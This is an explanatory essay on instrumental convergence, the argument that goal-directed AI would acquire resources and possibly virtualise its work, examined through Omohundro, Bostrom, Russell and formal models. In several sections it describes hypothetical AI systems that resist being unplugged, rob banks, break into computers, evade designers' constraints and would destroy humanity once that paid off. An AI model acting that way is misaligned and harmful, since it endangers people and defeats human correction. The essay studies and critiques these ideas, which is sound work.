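# Why goal-directed AI systems might acquire resources, and whether they would convert them into digital form

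## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different goals would share some intermediate goals, such as getting more resources, because these help with almost any goal. Since the 2000s, a number of writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a capable AI system would try to obtain more energy, matter, space, time and computing power almost regardless of the purpose its designers gave it, and that it would remake its surroundings in the process. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), also predicted that efficiency would push such systems to replace physical things with virtual ones. The argument concerns hypothetical systems with clear goals and great ability. How far it applies to the AI systems that companies run today is a separate, largely empirical question.

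### An agent that makes paperclips

The usual illustration is a machine that makes paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers mistakenly giving a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) the top goal of making paperclips. The system turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately arbitrary. Nothing about paperclips suggests conquest, so if conquest follows anyway, its cause must be something other than the content of the goal.

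An agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on a goal. The standard model of one comes from economics, and Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, laid out how it works. The agent has a utility function, U, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. It also has beliefs, P, in the form of probabilities. It lists the actions open to it, estimates how likely each outcome would be after each action, and computes the expected utility of every action a:

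EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. It takes the action with the highest total, observes what happens, and revises its probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. To say that such an agent wants or values something means only that its utility function gives higher numbers to outcomes that contain it.

Suppose the paperclip agent has one day left to work and its utility function counts paperclips. It can run its old machine and make 1,000 for certain, or it can spend the morning trying to get a better machine, with a 60 per cent chance of ending the day with 3,000 paperclips and a 40 per cent chance of ending it with none. Using the old machine has an expected utility of 1,000, and trying to get a better one has an expected utility of 0.6 × 3,000 = 1,800. The agent therefore tries to get the better machine, even though its utility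 function contains no term for machines.

Paperclips are this agent's final goal, the thing it values for its own sake. The better machine is an instrumental goal. The agent pursues it only because it helps produce paperclips, and would drop it if it learned that it didn't. Intelligence is also an instrumental goal. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that the agent would improve its own intelligence to get more paperclips, but would not value intelligence for its own sake.

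Real systems need not fit this model. According to *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical reading of Omohundro's argument, one of his key assumptions is that AI systems will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. A system that acts on habits, or whose goals change with its instructions, might never do so, and predictions based on the formula above would then hold only approximately or not at all.

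Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the word "drives" for the instrumental goals he expects in nearly all goal-directed AI systems, and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The word has misled people, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoided it because it suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists. He points out that most people in modern societies have good instrumental reason to file a tax return, since it averts trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI system's reason to acquire energy would be of the same kind.

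A resource is anything scarce that an agent can use for many different goals. Steel wire hardly counts because it is useful to a paperclip maker but few others, while the energy used to make the wire would be useful to almost any agent. Omohundro names space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work) as the four basic resources that any computation or physical work requires. Money and computing power also count because agents can exchange or apply them widely. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would benefit from computing power to run its algorithms and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

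### Four claims that writers run together

The popular version of the argument, in which the paperclip maker consumes the planet, contains several claims, and they need different evidence:

1. More resources would help with most goals (the usefulness claim).
2. Agents will therefore acquire more resources (the acquisition claim).
3. In doing so they will rearrange their surroundings (the rearrangement claim).
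4. They will prefer digital means to physical ones (the digital claim).

The step from usefulness to acquisition is easy to miss because the best-known formulations make it within a single sentence. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence says that attaining certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The first half is a fact about means and ends, and the second is a forecast of behaviour. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, is more careful. He concludes that a chess player should try to get more resources if "having more resources helps you play better chess". That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how often the condition holds and whether a real system does what it should.

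The usefulness claim has exceptions. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and acquiring a second power station would work against that goal. Because such exceptions exist but look contrived, the claim is about "most" goals. But "most" requires some way of counting goals, and much of the later mathematical dispute is about how to count them.

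An agent may leave resources alone even when they would be useful to it. In the example above, the new machine was worth a day's work at a 60 per cent chance of success. At 30 per cent, its expected utility falls to 900 and the agent stays with the old one. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applied this kind of reasoning to conflict with humanity. An AI system that might plausibly win such a conflict, but could not be confident of it, has less reason to start one than an all-powerful system would, even though the resources would be just as useful to both. The choice depends on whether cooperating or fighting has the higher expected utility.

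Shulman's point also shows that the acquisition claim implies little about how a system would get resources. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others have, and adds that systems would develop new methods for using existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy. An agent that buys more electricity has acquired resources. Concluding that it would steal instead requires showing that stealing is the better option, given the risks and whatever else its utility function contains.

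An agent may also fail to do what would help it, and humans are the obvious test case. Omohundro cited people's desire for self-improvement as evidence for his thesis. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that many people have no such desire and should count as evidence against it, unless one assumes that AI systems would differ from these people or that the people would change if made superintelligent. The case study judges this assumption plausible, but Omohundro's paper offers no real evidence for it. The same reply could be made about acquiring resources, since many able people stop earning well before they have to.

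The rearrangement claim is about side effects. Anna Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared AI systems with people who paved over forests because they had other uses for the land, though they had nothing against trees. The comparison fits an agent that needs land, ore or sunlight. It fits less well for an agent that buys shares or copies itself onto idle servers, which gains resources but leaves the landscape largely unchanged. Rearrangement can also occur without acquisition. A paperclip agent confined to a single workshop that it already controls will still cut up the filing cabinets for the metal.

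None of the four claims guarantees the next, and a later one can be true even if an earlier one is false. A system might hoard computing power because its training happened to reward hoarding, even if extra computing power helped with very few goals. Seeing this in an experiment would show that the system acquires resources, but not why. Similarly, an agent with a fixed amount of hardware and no interest in more could still prefer to do everything digitally.

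### Three things "digital" might mean

The digital claim began as an aside in Omohundro's 2007 talk. He said that there is "tremendous economic pressure to convert things from being physical to being virtual", and added that he did not cherish the trend. Replacing a physical object or process with a computed one is usually called virtualisation. Omohundro's sentence covers at least three predictions, which the example of the paperclip agent helps to distinguish.

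The planning claim is that an agent will think and test digitally before it acts. The paperclip agent simulates ten thousand designs for a wire-bending machine and builds the best one, much as human engineers already do. Its output is still steel. Omohundro said at Stanford that this kind of planning has a natural limit, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further about how to act.

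The hardware claim is that an agent will turn matter into computers. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, suggested that a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Bostrom extends the idea to agents with small and local concerns. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use material from elsewhere to build computers that calculate better ways of running that planet. Omohundro (2010), in *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, goes further and imagines structures in which every atom and bond has a precise position, so that "matter becomes computational". Turning a planet into processors still means physically taking it apart, so for anyone living there the hardware claim is a version of the rearrangement claim.

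The fulfilment claim is that the agent would meet the goal itself in digital form. Whether it could depends on what its utility function counts. If the function counts steel paperclips, a billion simulated ones have no value to the agent, however high their fidelity (the amount of physical detail that the digital version reproduces). If the goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, any result is digital. A badly specified goal can also allow digital fulfilment. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. If the robot's goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can change the register without playing, but doing so would not help if its goal were to win actual games.

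Each of the three can be true while the other two are false. A manufacturer with one laptop can plan digitally, build no computers and sell real paperclips. An agent that valued processors for their own sake would turn matter into hardware but might never switch it on. An agent that wants one correct proof can find it on the machine it already has, and it has no physical action to rehearse first.

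Omohundro's own support for the digital claim mixes the three. In his 2010 slides, he first says that moving bits is much cheaper than moving atoms, which bears on planning and to some degree on fulfilment. He then gives the examples of telepresence, virtual worlds and the Nike brand, which he calls a virtual story beyond the shoes. In each example, the customer is a person who wants an experience or an association, which a digital product can supply. These examples are decent evidence about people, but they apply to an AI system only if its goal resembles a wish for an experience, and a goal defined by a count of steel objects does not.

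### How the argument developed

Omohundro gave his talk on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI in San Francisco. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on software that could understand and improve itself, and he wanted to know whether anyone could predict how such software would behave after many rounds of improvement. He argued that it would show four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. He summed up the third with a joke: "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." The accompanying paper, Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, placed virtualisation under efficiency, next to data compression and computation that wastes almost no energy. So from the beginning, the claim about digital form came from the drive to make good use of what the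 agent has, which is separate from the drive to acquire more.

Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* that November and published it in a conference volume in February 2008. It became the standard reference. Omohundro (2008) opens by asking whether a chess-playing robot could cause any harm, and argues that it could unless its designers take great care. The abstract covers acquiring resources and using them efficiently, but does not mention virtualisation.

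Bostrom restated the idea for philosophers in 2012, crediting Omohundro's two papers as pioneering. He paired instrumental convergence with what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This counters the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that making paperclips is pointless and stop. Bostrom discusses five convergent instrumental values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He does not include a preference for digital means, though he mentions simulated lives and civilisations as something an agent could spend computing power on. He says the convergence thesis can be used to predict which instrumental values an agent is likely to pursue, but not its particular actions.

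Up to this point, the case rested on verbal argument and thought experiments. Researchers have since built formal models to prove when an agent would take resources and for how many goals, and critics have disputed the proofs' assumptions. More recently, researchers have also been able to run experiments and study incidents using AI systems that write code and operate computers on their own.

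## Why more resources help with most goals

The verbal argument for acquiring resources rests on four premises:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.
2. Anything it might do, from solving an equation to digging a mine, uses space, time, matter and free energy.
3. With more of these resources it could bring about more outcomes, including some that its utility function rates higher.
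4. Getting the extra resources costs less than they bring.

If all four are true of an agent, it will acquire resources. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, Omohundro adapted an old joke that programmers are devices for converting pizza into code, describing rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility".

The argument applies so widely because every action uses physical resources. Goals as different as winning at chess and bringing about world peace both take time and energy. This shows only that an agent needs some resources. The case for acquiring more than enough depends on the further claim that extra resources make better outcomes possible.

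Omohundro's most concrete support for this claim comes from software. He explained at Stanford that a program can usually run faster if it takes up more space, because it can store answers it needs repeatedly instead of working them out each time. In the extreme case, it stores the answer to every possible input in a table and just looks up the one it needs. He observed that more space never hurts, though the benefit generally shrinks as the program grows.

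*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a general version of "never hurts". Call a complete plan for what to do in every situation a policy, π, and its expected value V(π). Let Π₁ be the set of policies open to the agent now, and Π₂ the set open to it with more resources. If Π₂ contains everything in Π₁, and the old policies keep their values and cost nothing extra, then

sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁

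where "sup" means the highest value that the agent can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The reason is simple: the agent can always ignore the new options and do what it would have done anyway.

The result is weaker than it may look. The inequality is only "at least as high", so extra resources may make no difference. For example, a ton of steel would not help a program that calculates pi. The inequality also applies to the best available policy, whereas a system that has learned its behaviour may use its new options badly. Most importantly, it assumes that the system gets these options without having to acquire them. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, changes the environment and can provoke other people to respond.

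Suppose a chess robot wins one game an hour. A second processor would raise this to 1.5 games an hour, but getting it would take 20 hours, during which the robot couldn't play. With 100 hours left, the robot would win 100 games without the processor and 80 × 1.5 = 120 with it. With 50 hours left, it would win 50 games without the processor and 30 × 1.5 = 45 with it. Whether the same processor is worth getting therefore depends on how much time is left.

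The assumption that an agent maximises expected utility turns the fact that resources are useful into a prediction that the agent will acquire them. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this step needs its own defence. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An expected-utility maximiser with the same values would not rob the bank either, since it would assign low utility to outcomes in which it had done so. His example is therefore compatible with maximisation, but it shows that an agent's decision to acquire something also depends on the damage to everything else it values, so knowing one of its goals is not enough to predict what it will do.

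Thorstad points out that agents can seek resources to different degrees. Most people want some money, few would do serious harm to get it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Anyone who argues that AI systems would disempower humanity has to show that they would seek resources to that extreme degree, which is a much stronger claim than that they would seek some resources.

### The chess robot

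In the 2013 version of Omohundro's chess robot example, the robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot would break into computers for processing power and rob banks for money. It would prefer to get resources early, because it could then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. This gives it a reason to explore, eventually in space. It would also try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it couldn't win games while unplugged. It would do all this without being programmed to, because at each step it takes the action that leads to more wins, and its utility function doesn't penalize hurting people.

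Forbidding the robot to get money in one way leaves money just as useful for winning at chess, so the robot still has a reason to find another way. On the blog of his company, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro imagines that the robot has started robbing people at cash machines. Its designers give it an aversion to coming within ten feet of a cash machine, so it robs people from just outside that distance. When they teach it that stealing is wrong, it finds a way of getting money that does not count as stealing. When they forbid it to use force, it hires someone else to use force.

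Many readers find the robot absurd. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post by the Utrecht University research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, explains why. It points out that a chess program searches a space its programmers defined, which consists of chess positions and moves, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. Extra computing power would let the program search more of the game, but could never lead it to consider a robbery. Replying that a future program could have a wider search space, the post says, assumes what Omohundro needs to prove. It gives the example of a military drone that can already identify and kill people. If someone taught the drone chess, nobody should be surprised if it killed its opponent.

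The objection is right about chess engines, but the argument still applies to them within the game. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2015) describes a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. It rated each position by adding up several features, and it learned from experience how to weight them. Hibbard then added another feature, which was the number of moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves. Available moves worked like a resource, since having more of them helped the program win, but the program could look for them only on the board.

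Omohundro's robot is a different kind of machine because he assumes it can act in the world and predict the results. The Utrecht objection therefore narrows the range of systems the argument covers, but does not refute it for systems like this robot. An AI system that operates a computer has a far wider search space than a chess engine. It can start other programs and reach other machines, and its developers may have given it these abilities for ordinary work.

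### Whether self-improvement makes systems rational

Few AI systems start out as expected-utility maximisers, but Omohundro argues that self-improvement will turn a system into one, whether it begins as a neural network, a theorem prover or something else.

The mathematics behind this comes from economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, proved that anyone who obeys certain axioms of rational choice acts as if maximising expected utility. Omohundro saw no reason to expect a complicated AI system to obey these axioms, so he recast the proof in terms of the resources an agent would lose by breaking them. He calls anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefiting the agent by its own standards a vulnerability.

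Circular preferences are the simplest example of a vulnerability that makes an agent waste resources. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley could drive around the bay forever, spending time and fuel without ending up anywhere better. Inconsistent beliefs can cause similar losses. An agent that gives a horse a 60 per cent chance of winning and also a 60 per cent chance of losing would pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the horse wins, and 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it loses. It would spend $1.20 and get back one dollar whether the horse wins or loses. Economists call this a Dutch book. According to Omohundro's theorem, a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove each vulnerability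 it finds, so it should move towards maximisation over time.

How far a system goes in removing its irrationalities depends on how many resources the repairs take. Bostrom notes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or refuses to bet, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of sorting them out. He mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Omohundro allowed for this in a 2008 talk, where he said that a self-improving system would want to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". With that condition, the theorem supports the more modest conclusion that the system has a reason to fix faults that waste more resources than repairing them would take, and it may keep many others.

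Self-improvement also carries a risk for the system itself. Omohundro notes that a change that subtly altered its goals could make it act badly, by its current standards, for its entire future, so it would want to understand itself in detail first. The legal scholar Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI system able to improve itself would in principle have reason to fear more capable systems, which makes self-improvement less likely than people generally assume. If he is right, the process that Omohundro relies on to make systems rational may seldom happen.

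Developers train a system by adjusting it over many rounds according to how well it performs, and the system need not look for faults in its own design. Omohundro's remarks about evolution therefore fit training better than his remarks about self-improvement do. Evolution removes irrational behaviour only in situations that arise. His example is a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Its ancestors had never met a shiny bumper. A self-improving system, by contrast, would consider situations it had not yet faced. Training, like evolution, corrects waste where it occurs, so the argument gives reason to expect a trained system to use resources sensibly on tasks that resemble its training tasks, but much less reason to expect consistent maximisation on other tasks.

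Omohundro later tried to cover such systems with a model he called the Rationally-Shaped Mind, which he outlined on the Self-Aware Systems blog in 2011. In this model, a fully rational mind designs or adapts a mind with limited computing power. He reported that the limited mind shows the same drives as a fully rational one "in many regimes". This extends the argument to systems shaped by someone else, but human developers are not fully rational and may reward behaviour they did not intend.

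Training can even lead an agent to acquire things that do not help it. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Keys had been useful in training, and the agent kept gathering them when extra keys had no use. This is nearly the opposite of Omohundro's prediction that an agent acquires things only because they help.

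Thorstad doubts that language models would make such a mistake, because they have learned from text covering almost all areas of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, about the idea, and it replied that hoarding unused keys would be counterproductive. This shows the model could recognise the error when someone pointed to it, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do by itself during a long task.

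### The resource balance principle

The standard formula for expected utility does not show why computing power is useful. Hibbard notes that his own mathematical framework assumes the agent can finish its calculations within a single time step, so a faster processor would not improve its choices. Explaining why computing power helps requires treating thinking as something that uses resources, as Omohundro does with what he calls the resource balance principle.

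Omohundro derives a rule for dividing resources from the case of two programs that share a fixed amount of space. The goal is to minimize their total running time. If a little more space would speed up one program more than the other, moving space to that program shortens the total. At the best division, therefore, an extra unit of space would save the same amount of time in either program. Omohundro compares this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressures are equal. The same reasoning applies to the space in a body for heart and lungs, or to an agent's memory. The agent should keep all the details of a lesson about tigers that could save its life, but it can discard a record of something that will never happen again.

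Suppose the chess robot has 100 units of hardware. It gives x units to searching through possible moves, which adds 6√x to its expected utility, and y units to its memory of past games, which adds 8√y. The marginal value of each, meaning the gain from one more unit, is the derivative: 3/√x for search and 4/√y for memory. Setting these equal gives √y = (4/3)√x, so y is 16/9 of x. Since the two must add up to 100, search gets 36 units and memory gets 64. The utility is 6 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 100. The same calculation for larger amounts gives:

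| Total units | Search | Memory | Utility | Gain from one more unit (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 144 | 256 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 900 | 324 | 576 | 300 | 0.17 |

More hardware always helps the robot, but each additional unit helps less. The first 100 units bring a utility of 100. The next 100 points of utility take another 300 units, and the 100 after that take 500 more. Diminishing returns can limit how much the robot acquires once acquiring resources has a downside.

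The square roots are only an illustration, and some goals benefit from resources differently. If a proof needs at least 500 units of memory, adding memory brings no benefit until the total reaches 500. But Omohundro said that the pattern he described for program size, in which each addition brings less benefit than the one before, is very common for other resources too.

The example also shows when an agent can do without more resources. If the robot had put all 100 units into search, its utility would be 60, and dividing them properly would raise this to 100 without any new hardware. Like virtualisation, this kind of improvement falls under Omohundro's efficiency drive. It is attractive because the agent only has to find and make the improvement once, and then benefits for as long as it runs. But the gains are limited. An even split already gives a utility of about 99, so perfecting the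 balance adds only about one more point. To improve further, the robot needs either a better way of using its hardware or more hardware.

Looking for resources also uses resources, so the same principle applies to acquisition. The robot should spend a unit on acquisition if the expected return is higher than from search or memory. A system with very little hardware gains the most from each extra unit, but it also loses the most by diverting one from its work. Whether a small or a large system has the stronger reason to acquire more therefore depends on how the resources needed to acquire each extra unit change as the system grows.

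### Bostrom's account of resource acquisition

If each additional resource brings less benefit, one might expect a very capable system to stop acquiring more once it has enough. Bostrom considers a version of this argument. People gather far more than they need to survive, in large part because wealth brings status, friends and mates. A superintelligence with no society to impress might seem to need only enough hardware to run its mind, perhaps with some virtual reality.

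Bostrom rejects this conclusion for two reasons. First, the value of resources depends on what an agent's technology lets it do with them, and a sufficiently advanced agent could use any ordinary kind of matter or energy to make almost anything. Second, the agent could use these resources to run faster and for longer, keep backups and build defences, and he thinks such projects could easily consume more than one planet's worth.

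Acquiring resources would also become easier. Bostrom imagines von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find on the way. The agent would need to build and launch only the first probe, and its copies would carry out the rest of the expansion. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little value. In the example above, a robot with a million units would gain only about 0.005 from one more, but getting it would still be worthwhile if the effort subtracted only 0.001 from that gain.

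Bostrom's account applies most clearly to what he calls a singleton, a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can decide global policy alone. If an agent can't get resources easily, or lacks the technology to turn them into something useful, acquiring them may not be worthwhile. If it has equally powerful competitors, they may have already taken everything within its reach. If it only suspects that such competitors exist, its decision also involves strategic considerations that he says nobody yet fully understands.

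His case for unlimited acquisition does not apply to existing AI systems, because none has self-copying spacecraft or a world without rivals. But his more general point about technology still applies. A resource becomes attractive when it is easy to get and easy to convert into what the agent values. For a program that runs on ordinary computers, idle processing time could meet both conditions long before iron ore or sunlight did.

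An agent's behaviour can change with its situation even if its goal does not. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation leads to the most decimals. If it later expected to calculate more by destroying the human species, it would immediately try to do so. An agent's good conduct under one set of conditions would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave under another.

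### Drives, goals or actions

Hibbard accepts that an agent would take resources from people if this served its utility function, but he objects to the usual terms for this behaviour. In his framework, the agent chooses every action to maximise the sum of its future utility, with later utility counting for less, and has no drives or goals except those that the utility function expresses. He therefore replaces the terms "basic AI drives", used by Omohundro, and "instrumental goals", used by Bostrom, with "unintended instrumental actions". He thinks it especially important not to picture these actions as forces independent of the utility function and in conflict with it.

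Omohundro would predict the same behaviour. He calls the drives economic, meaning that a system does not have to obey them but is worse off if it doesn't. The wording matters more for what designers should do. Someone who thinks of acquisition as a drive may try to restrain it by adding a second force, such as the aversion to cash machines, while leaving the chess goal unchanged. The robot then has as much reason as before to find a way around the aversion. On Hibbard's view, the robot robs people because robbery scores well under its utility function, so the remedy is to change that function. He points out that if people prefer a history in which AI systems do not spy, lie or manipulate, some utility function expresses this preference.

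Although such a function exists, people may not be able to write it down. Hibbard believes that harmful instrumental actions are too numerous and subtle to list, so he proposes that AI systems learn human values statistically instead. Omohundro similarly proposes that designers give the chess robot compassionate and altruistic values from the start, because it would resist having them added later. Both proposals depend on getting those values right, and both accounts imply that a rule covering only the known offences would fail.

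The two descriptions can also lead to different predictions about when acquisition stops. An agent that takes resources only for the results will stop once the results no longer justify it, while a system with an actual drive might continue. The key-collecting agent did continue, so "drive" may be the better word for what some trained systems have, even if Hibbard is right about ideal maximisers. Changing the task so that extra resources no longer help might not stop such a system from hoarding them.

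## How an optimiser uses up and rearranges things it does not care about

An agent can destroy something that is not part of its goal. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) writes that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values. He adds that if people care about one of those other variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

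The unlisted variables change because they compete with the listed ones for something scarce. Suppose an agent controls 100 hectares of forest and can clear any part of it for a factory. A factory on x hectares adds 20√x to the agent's utility, and each hectare of remaining forest adds w. The agent chooses x to maximise

U(x) = 20√x + w(100 − x)

If the utility function leaves the forest out, w is 0. Every extra hectare of factory adds some utility, so the agent clears all 100 hectares. This is a numerical version of Salamon's paved-over forest example.

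Now let the forest count for something. One more hectare of factory adds about 10/√x. This gain shrinks as the factory grows, but it is still 1 when the factory covers all the land. For any w up to 1, the agent therefore clears everything. Above 1, it stops clearing when 10/√x equals w, which happens at 100/w² hectares:

| Value of a hectare of forest (w) | Factory (hectares) | Forest (hectares) | Utility |
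|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 1.25 | 64 | 36 | 205 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 250 |

A small positive value is not enough to save any of the forest. At w = 0.9, the agent values the standing forest at 90 but still clears all of it, because every hectare is worth more as factory land.

How much the agent must value the forest to keep any of it depends on the agent's circumstances. If better machinery doubled the factory's output to 40√x, the last hectare would add 2, and a forest worth 1.25 per hectare would disappear even though the agent cared about it as much as before. More land would have the opposite effect. With 400 hectares and the original machinery, the last hectare of factory would add only 0.5, so at w = 0.9 the factory would stop at about 123 hectares and the other 277 would stay forest. But if the agent didn't value the forest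 at all (w = 0), no amount of extra land would save any of it.

The outcome also depends on whether the agent values every hectare equally. If y hectares of forest added 5√y, the first few would be so valuable that the agent would always keep some, but with these numbers it would keep only about six of the hundred.

Russell wrote that this "often" happens, but the web page *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* cites the fundamental theorem of linear programming and calls the result certain when a system optimises a linear function over a convex region with straight edges. The theorem explains all-or-nothing outcomes. If the factory added a steady 2 per hectare, the agent would clear all the forest when w was below 2 and none of it when w was above 2. But the theorem establishes only that, if there is a best solution, at least one lies at a corner of the region,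 and an unlisted variable need not be at its limit there. Suppose the factory cools its machines with water from a lake and can run at full output only when the lake is half full. The agent would then keep the lake half full, without caring about lakes. And if the factory had no use for more than 60 hectares, the agent would have no reason to clear the other 40 or to keep them.

### Objectives that leave something out

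In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of Russell's point. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world but give a robot an objective that lists only J of them. Increasing any attribute uses more of a shared budget, and each attribute has a minimum value. If the robot keeps improving its score and the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unlisted attribute slightly, spend the freed budget on a listed one, and score higher, so the world would not yet have settled.

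Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective counts only revenue and engagement. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 1, and that diversity and well-being start at 7. The designers' utility, the sum of all four, starts at 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, this sum first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, so designers who looked only at the early results would think the system was working. The sum then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

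Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may not be a bad one. How much people lose depends on how low the unlisted attributes can fall and how much people mind. The theorem also assumes that all attributes draw on the same budget. A workshop making paperclips in one city barely competes with a park in another, so the park is safe even if the objective doesn't list it. If the agent could buy land in both cities, the park and the paperclips would draw on the same budget. Acquiring resources can therefore give an agent a reason to use up a larger number of unlisted things.

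The same paper proposes two remedies. The first is a robot that leaves unchanged every attribute its objective leaves out, so that any gain by that objective is a real gain for people. But the designers would have to protect many things they had failed to write down in the first place. The second is for people to keep revising the objective, which works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

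Even an objective that includes everything people value can fail, as the forest at w = 0.9 shows. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that rise with every attribute people value but may weigh those attributes differently than people do. They prove that for every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some objective of this kind ranks that state highest. This includes whichever of those states people like least. Their example is a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The proof does not show how common such objectives are, and Cross and colleagues explain that estimating how often training would produce one requires further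 assumptions about which objectives training favours.

### A model of taking resources from elsewhere

In these examples, the agent already controls whatever it uses up. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) asked when an agent would enter a part of the world that doesn't matter to its goal and take resources to use elsewhere.

Their model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action. The agent allocates resources to the regions from a shared pool, and the resources allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and unallocated resources stay in the pool. A resource is anything that makes actions possible. It could be energy or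 ore, but also a technology, or a spacecraft that the agent needs to act in distant regions.

A strategy is a complete schedule of actions and allocations, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources for each step when it gets there. The agent carries out a feasible strategy with the highest utility. Utility depends only on the final state of the universe, s, and is a sum over the regions:

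U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in. Suppose the paperclip agent's universe consists of a workshop and an inhabited valley, and its utility function counts only the paperclips in the workshop. It is indifferent to the valley, so it can have only instrumental reasons for acting there.

Whether an optimiser has a reason to use up or rearrange a region it does not care about depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch. This is a series of actions in the region that returns everything the agent allocates to it and, at some point, also produces something new. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with is a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, because every step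 must return what the agent put in. The panels therefore qualify only if a single time step covers both making them and recovering the energy.

The main theorem assumes that, with extra resources, the agent could achieve more utility in the workshop than it can using nothing from the valley. It also assumes that a cheap lunch in the valley would supply those resources without tying up anything the workshop needs. Under these assumptions, every optimal strategy includes at least one action that produces resources in the valley.

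For example, the agent's best possible utility might be 50 without the valley's timber and 58 with it. Since changes to the valley do not themselves affect utility, any strategy that takes nothing from it falls short by at least 8 and cannot be optimal. If the timber would not improve the result, a weaker theorem applies. Some optimal strategy still takes the timber, because taking it loses nothing, but another may leave the valley alone.

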